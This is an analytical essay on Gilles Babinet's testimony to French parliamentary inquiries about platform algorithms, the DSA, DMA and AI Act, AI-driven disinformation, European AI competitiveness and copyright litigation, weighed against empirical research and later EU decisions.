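At the TikTok hearing, Babinet complained that platforms obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose through design. People click "accept" on cookie notices because refusing takes longer. Meta lets users download their personal data, as the GDPR requires, but in a compressed file that he considers useless to anyone who can't code. Researchers don't get the data they are legally entitled to. He thought legislators should specify how a service must work, down to the code, and suggested a single cookie setting in the browser. The Commission proposed a similar setting in November 2025.

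Babinet had already raised this theme in a 2018 interview with the Institut Montaigne, where he imagined independent bodies connecting to Facebook through a programming interface to measure the spread of false news in real time. He thought the future legitimacy of states might depend on such "algorithmic regulations".

The X decision supports part of his complaint. The Commission fined X for misleading users with its paid blue ticks, for an inadequate archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers. Two later findings, neither of them final, deal more directly with the algorithm. The preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook in July 2026 covered infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed over a "rabbit hole effect", as Euronews'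 *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported.

His concern with design also explains why he opposed banning social networks for children under 15. He said a ban would imply that the networks are safe after that age, and compared this to treating cigarettes as dangerous only to children. Laure Miller, the inquiry's rapporteur, answered that France both forbids selling tobacco to minors and warns everyone else about it. Her argument was stronger, because his analogy doesn't rule out doing both. But the inquiry's chairman, Arthur Delaporte, added that some of the young people who had killed themselves were 16, so a limit of 15 would not have protected them.

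### Choosing your own algorithm

Babinet calls algorithm interchangeability "absolutely fundamental" and wants a new part of the DSA to require it. A social network normally collects posts that a user might see, scores them, and displays them in order of score. Under his proposal, the user could choose someone else to do the scoring. For example, a newspaper might offer a ranking that favours sourced reporting, and a user could apply it without leaving Instagram or X.

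Bluesky already works much like this. Anyone can run a server that selects posts for a feed by its own rules. When a user opens the feed, the server sends a list of posts and Bluesky displays them. Mastodon, his other example, fits less well because its main feed is chronological and users mostly choose their server and app.

The existing laws require much less than this. Article 27 of the DSA lets users switch between versions of a feed where the platform offers several, and Article 38 requires very large services to offer a version without profiling. The platform still writes every version. Article 7 of the DMA, which covers messaging, does not affect the order of posts on Instagram.

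Before Babinet became co-chair, the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) had studied how far to open up social networks. Its *Concurrence et régulation des plateformes* (2020) considered three kinds of interoperability: keeping one's contacts after moving to a new network, exchanging private messages, and viewing or posting content across networks. The council was cautious about all three. It thought users might not want interoperability, since many already use several networks, and that moving personal data around could weaken privacy. If the government insisted on requiring interoperability, the council preferred a minimal requirement for the largest networks, starting with messages or with viewing content. The DMA later required interoperability for messaging.

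In the Conseil national du numérique's *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024), three others at the council, Joëlle Toledano, Anne Alombert and Jean Cattan, went much further than Babinet. They proposed a choice of feeds, browser add-ons, and outside companies that would compete to recommend or moderate posts. They admitted that this would need funding from more advertising or subscriptions, or volunteers' time. Babinet's shorter proposal doesn't address cost.

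### Would a different feed help?

Much of Babinet's case for changing feeds rests on his "six to eight times" figure for hateful posts. He credited it to Stanford, but the closest well-known results come from elsewhere:

- In 2018 researchers at MIT found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people on Twitter.
- In 2021 researchers in New York and Grenoble found that news pages known for misinformation drew six times as much engagement on Facebook as reliable ones.
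- Also in 2021, Rathje and colleagues found that words about political opponents predicted sharing 6.7 times as strongly as moral and emotional words did.

Any of these could have turned into his figure as people repeated it. None measures how much an algorithm amplifies hatred.

Milli and colleagues came closer in an experiment on Twitter in February 2023. They compared the posts that the algorithm chose for 806 users with the posts that the same users would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in chronological order. The shares expressing hostility towards the other political side were 46% and 38%. At least on these measures, the algorithm increased anger and hostility by about a fifth, far less than sixfold.

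A chronological feed also has problems. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned one to some of more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users for three months. Those users spent less time on Facebook and saw roughly half as much uncivil content, but they saw about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. This supports Babinet's argument that the option without profiling that the DSA requires is not enough, since a chronological feed is the easiest way for a platform to provide such an option.

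The most encouraging result for Babinet comes from Piccardi and colleagues (2025), who changed people's feeds on X without the company's help. Their browser add-on used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down. After ten days, the participants who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the experiment was short, and it shows that an outsider can rerank a commercial feed. However, the researchers chose the ranking, whereas Babinet would leave the choice to users, and those who enjoy hostile posts could keep them.

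Vincent Champain, who heads the think tank Observatoire du long terme and testified beside Babinet, said that services such as Bluesky already let people adjust what they see but struggle to draw them away from a rival with hundreds of millions of users. He suggested that a consortium of European media build its own platform. Babinet's proposal is a better answer than Champain's because users would not have to move. Denis told the TikTok inquiry that two-thirds of the users her authority had questioned felt trapped by the app and would rather use another. But most people keep the default settings, so a right to choose an algorithm might do little for them.

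Privacy is a harder problem, because an outside algorithm needs data about the user, and often about the user's friends, to rank posts well. Cambridge Analytica got its data from an app that used Facebook's programming interface, and in 2018 Babinet wanted to make the same kind of access compulsory.

In 2022 Asma Mhalla called the DSA necessary but insufficient, partly because Europe lacks an industry of its own and partly because laws are easier to write than to apply. She said the volume of posts forces platforms to automate moderation, which leaves some of the courts' work to software. Babinet himself complained about enforcement in 2025, which supports her view. His proposal would add to regulators' work, since someone would have to decide which outside algorithms may connect to a platform and whose data they may see.

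## How he connects platform power to AI governance

Babinet thinks AI makes social networks more dangerous to democracy, but that it may also give European companies another chance to compete with American ones. He made both points to the foreign affairs committee on 4 June 2025. In December 2022 he had talked about AI mostly as an opportunity.

### Opportunities before risks

In 2022, one week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Maxime Minot, a conservative deputy, asked what safeguards should apply when public authorities use AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, Babinet answered that AI was a massive source of productivity and that people should grasp the opportunities before worrying about the risks. He did not deny the risks, but he thought France tended to overestimate them. He said the United States and China had understood that AI could bring economic and military dominance,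 while France's AI plan was too small and poorly carried out.

By June 2025 he was calling AI the greatest upheaval civilisation has ever faced, for better and for worse, and saying "we" were not at all prepared for it. He still expected unprecedented gains in productivity, even if the technology stopped improving. Economists disagree widely about the size of such gains. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected about 1% a year. Both estimates predate the much more capable systems of 2026.

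Babinet's 2022 and 2025 statements mostly concern different risks. Wanting tax offices and hospitals to use AI is consistent with fearing what a troll farm will do with it. But his emphasis on public administration also changed. In 2022, he answered a question about safeguards by warning against too much worry. In 2025, he said that citizens already distrusted state software such as Parcoursup, which handles university admissions, and that the distrust would grow as the software became more sophisticated. He wanted independent groups of citizens to help develop the software.

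### Automated disinformation

Babinet links AI to platform power mainly through disinformation. He said that foreign disinformation used to depend on human operators, and that automated systems were now producing a second generation of tools that could overwhelm democracies. AI makes hostile posts easy to produce, but a network's recommendation algorithm determines how many people see them, and he thinks the algorithm favours anger.

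He traced the strategy to Valery Gerasimov, the Russian chief of staff, who he said had set it out in the 2000s, but the article usually cited is from 2013. Mark Galeotti, who coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine", later apologised for it because Gerasimov had mainly been describing what he thought Western governments were doing. Russia has run such campaigns, but the doctrine explains them poorly.

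The other two witnesses agreed that AI had changed the economics. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, Vincent Champain said that one person without advanced computing skills could now do in a minute what had once taken many agents months. Laurent Guimier, a journalist and media executive, added that machine translation lets a campaign address immigrant communities in their own languages. Guillaume Bigot thought the manipulation was real but crude, so its effects were limited.

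Research on older campaigns supports Bigot. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts during the 2016 American election, and they found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. But AI may be more persuasive. In experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with chatbots shifted political opinions, and that the techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention. Babinet is therefore right to worry about distribution as well as production.

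### A "Swiss army" of citizens

Babinet did not want the government to decide what counts as foreign interference. He said that even a much better-funded agency would face accusations of interfering itself. Instead, he hoped that Café IA, the public meetings about AI, would eventually produce a "Swiss army" of citizens who would stand between the government and the public and sort interference from legitimate speech. He thought people would accept only this approach as impartial. He later suggested that the same citizens could fix faults in public digital services, correct biased algorithms and even help with some defence work, citing Ukraine's volunteers as an example.

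His worry about government is reasonable. Viginum, the French agency that detects foreign online campaigns, reports to the prime minister's services, and every government has an interest in how people judge posts during an election. There is also a precedent for volunteers in the Lithuanians who call themselves "elves" and have been exposing pro-Russian accounts since 2014.

But whether an account is engaged in interference depends on who is behind it, which volunteers usually can't tell from its posts. Michel Herbillon, a conservative deputy, reminded the hearing that France did not officially blame Russian military intelligence for the 2017 hack of Emmanuel Macron's campaign until April 2025. A citizens' panel without access to intelligence would probably not have been faster. Babinet also called a larger budget for Viginum indispensable, so he may have wanted the agency to gather evidence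 and citizens to judge it, but he did not say so.

He also did not say how to choose the citizens. Party activists and foreign agents could volunteer, and drawing names by lot, as for a jury, would make this harder. The existing meetings are designed for discussion, which is poor training for deciding whether a network of accounts is Russian. When the Conseil national du numérique organised a morning on AI with the CESE, the assembly in which unions, employers and associations advise the government, it aimed to bring together a diversity of voices.

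Independence would be difficult too. The real Swiss army is a part-time militia, but it takes orders from the federal government. Café IA also depends on the state, which replaced the council that created it.

Jérôme Buisson, of the Rassemblement national, objected to censorship more generally, saying that people sometimes need to hear their opponents' lies to form an opinion. How strong this objection is depends on what happens after the citizens reach a verdict, which Babinet left open. If the citizens could only attach a warning to a post, people could still read it and disagree.

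### The AI Act

Babinet thought the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, was of some use against disinformation. He complained that politics was holding back enforcement of both the AI Act and the DSA.

This was unfair to the AI Act, because little of it applied when he spoke in June 2025 beyond bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, and a duty to train staff. The law takes effect in stages, and ActuIA's *AI Act* lists the main dates as February 2025, August 2025 and August 2026. The most relevant rules, which require companies to mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes, were not due until August 2026. Even these can only help a little, since a hostile campaign can use a model that doesn't mark its output.

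His complaint fits the events of 2026 better. According to the Sénat, EU negotiators rushed to postpone some obligations due on 2 August 2026 because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) records the 16 June vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The new timetable delays two sets of rules that have little to do with disinformation. Those for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, move to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products move to August 2028.

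There was also political pressure, some of it from European industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. This is awkward for Babinet, who wants both stricter enforcement and stronger European companies.

He had taken part in a round table on this conflict in January 2024. The summary, Choiseul France's *Quelle place pour l'Europe dans la course à l'IA ?* (2024), warns against regulating from a position of industrial weakness and says that the rules for general-purpose models could add significant compliance costs. It does not attribute these opinions to any speaker. No column or interview from 2025 or 2026 has been found in which Babinet discusses the delay, so whether he would accept it is unknown.

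### A new cycle for European companies

According to Babinet, each phase of the internet begins when a technology matures and people find new uses for it. In 2025, he saw a fairly narrow opening in AI for French or European companies. He expected AI to produce a new type of social network, with TikTok as a possible forerunner, and thought these companies might find a place there if they had enough capital and a unified home market.

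TikTok is stronger evidence for his theory than for his hopes for Europe. It recommended videos from strangers instead of posts from friends, which largely explains how it broke into a market that Facebook and YouTube seemed to have closed. But its owner, ByteDance, already had a large business in China and could afford to buy Musical.ly, an established video app. When feeds of AI-generated videos arrived in September 2025, two of the most prominent came from Meta and OpenAI.

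Europe has a stronger candidate in AI models, Mistral. At a hearing with the company, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*, Isabelle Rauch, who had also chaired Babinet's 2022 hearing, called it an exception because all its main competitors were from outside Europe. Mistral presents AI as a chance for Europe to catch up and lead, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told deputies on 12 May 2026 that the next two years would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of the value, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. Mensch has a commercial interest in both messages, since Mistral sells itself as the European alternative.

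Mistral still trails the leading American companies in late 2026 and has far less money. In September 2025, it received €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips. OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. According to Choiseul France, private investment in AI between 2013 and 2022 was $249 billion in the United States and $6.6 billion in France.

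The AI cycle may also close to newcomers. According to the Network Law Review (2025), foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, have increasing returns. As a model gains users, more developers build applications for it, and its owner gets better access to exclusive data and partnerships, which attracts still more users. But people can switch chatbots without persuading their friends to switch too. DeepSeek, a Chinese latecomer, came close to the American leaders in January 2025. In this respect, the market for models looks easier to enter than the market for AI-driven social networks, where Babinet saw an opening.

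The hardware the models run on is a harder problem. *'Getting control where we can'* (Gerut, 2026) points out that Europe wants sovereign AI but most of the chips come from the United States. Mistral's data centre near Paris, for example, uses Nvidia chips. In 2022 Babinet wanted the EU to have seven or eight plants able to make chips smaller than 12 nanometres, and named Intel and Taiwan's TSMC as companies that should build there. Intel began making such chips in Ireland in 2023 but cancelled its planned German plant in 2025. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden, but for less advanced chips. Babinet also ranked data centres among the secondary factors in sovereignty, but AI has since made them one of the industry's largest costs.

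Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, and Mistral sells its models through their services as well as directly. The companies that won earlier phases of digital technology can therefore profit from AI even when a European company succeeds in it. They may also buy that company. Chikirou warned the government in a written question, *Préserver Mistral AI*, about reports that Apple was considering buying Mistral. Babinet's 2022 argument for welcoming start-up acquisitions seems to allow such a sale, although Europe would lose its leading AI company.

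The DMA offers one way to limit this dependence. It covers cloud computing and virtual assistants, though not AI models as such. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services. In January 2026 it started to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data with competitors. Sharing search data resembles the data access that Babinet wanted Facebook to provide in 2018, but no statement by him on using the DMA against AI or cloud companies has come to light. A summary by the French economic institute OFCE of a seminar at which he spoke includes the question of whether competition law needs rethinking because the Gafam's data keeps others out of AI, but presents it as the seminar's question rather than his.

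### A decade of copyright cases

Frédéric Petit, a centrist deputy, asked Babinet in 2025 what would happen to intellectual property. Babinet expected about ten years of litigation before the law settled, possibly with different results in different countries, and thought it presumptuous to predict the outcome. He said Japanese decisions were the opposite of some American ones, though Japan's permissive approach comes mainly from a 2018 law, not from its courts. He also said *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI while announcing a partnership with Anthropic. He probably meant Amazon, an Anthropic investor that had signed a licensing deal with the newspaper the week before.

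Still, his forecast is plausible. In 2005 American authors sued Google for scanning books, and the case ended in 2016. In November 2025 a London court found that an image model did not contain copies of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics.

France's Darcos bill would have made it easier for rights holders to sue AI companies by presuming, in some circumstances, that a company had used their work. ActuIA's *AI Regulation* reported in May 2026 that the Assemblée nationale had dismissed the bill. That left rights holders to rely on Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires companies to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

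Champain was more worried about traffic. He said a search engine sends readers to the site that published the article, but an AI tool can answer the question itself and leave the site without visitors or payment. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google was using publishers' work this way without fair compensation.
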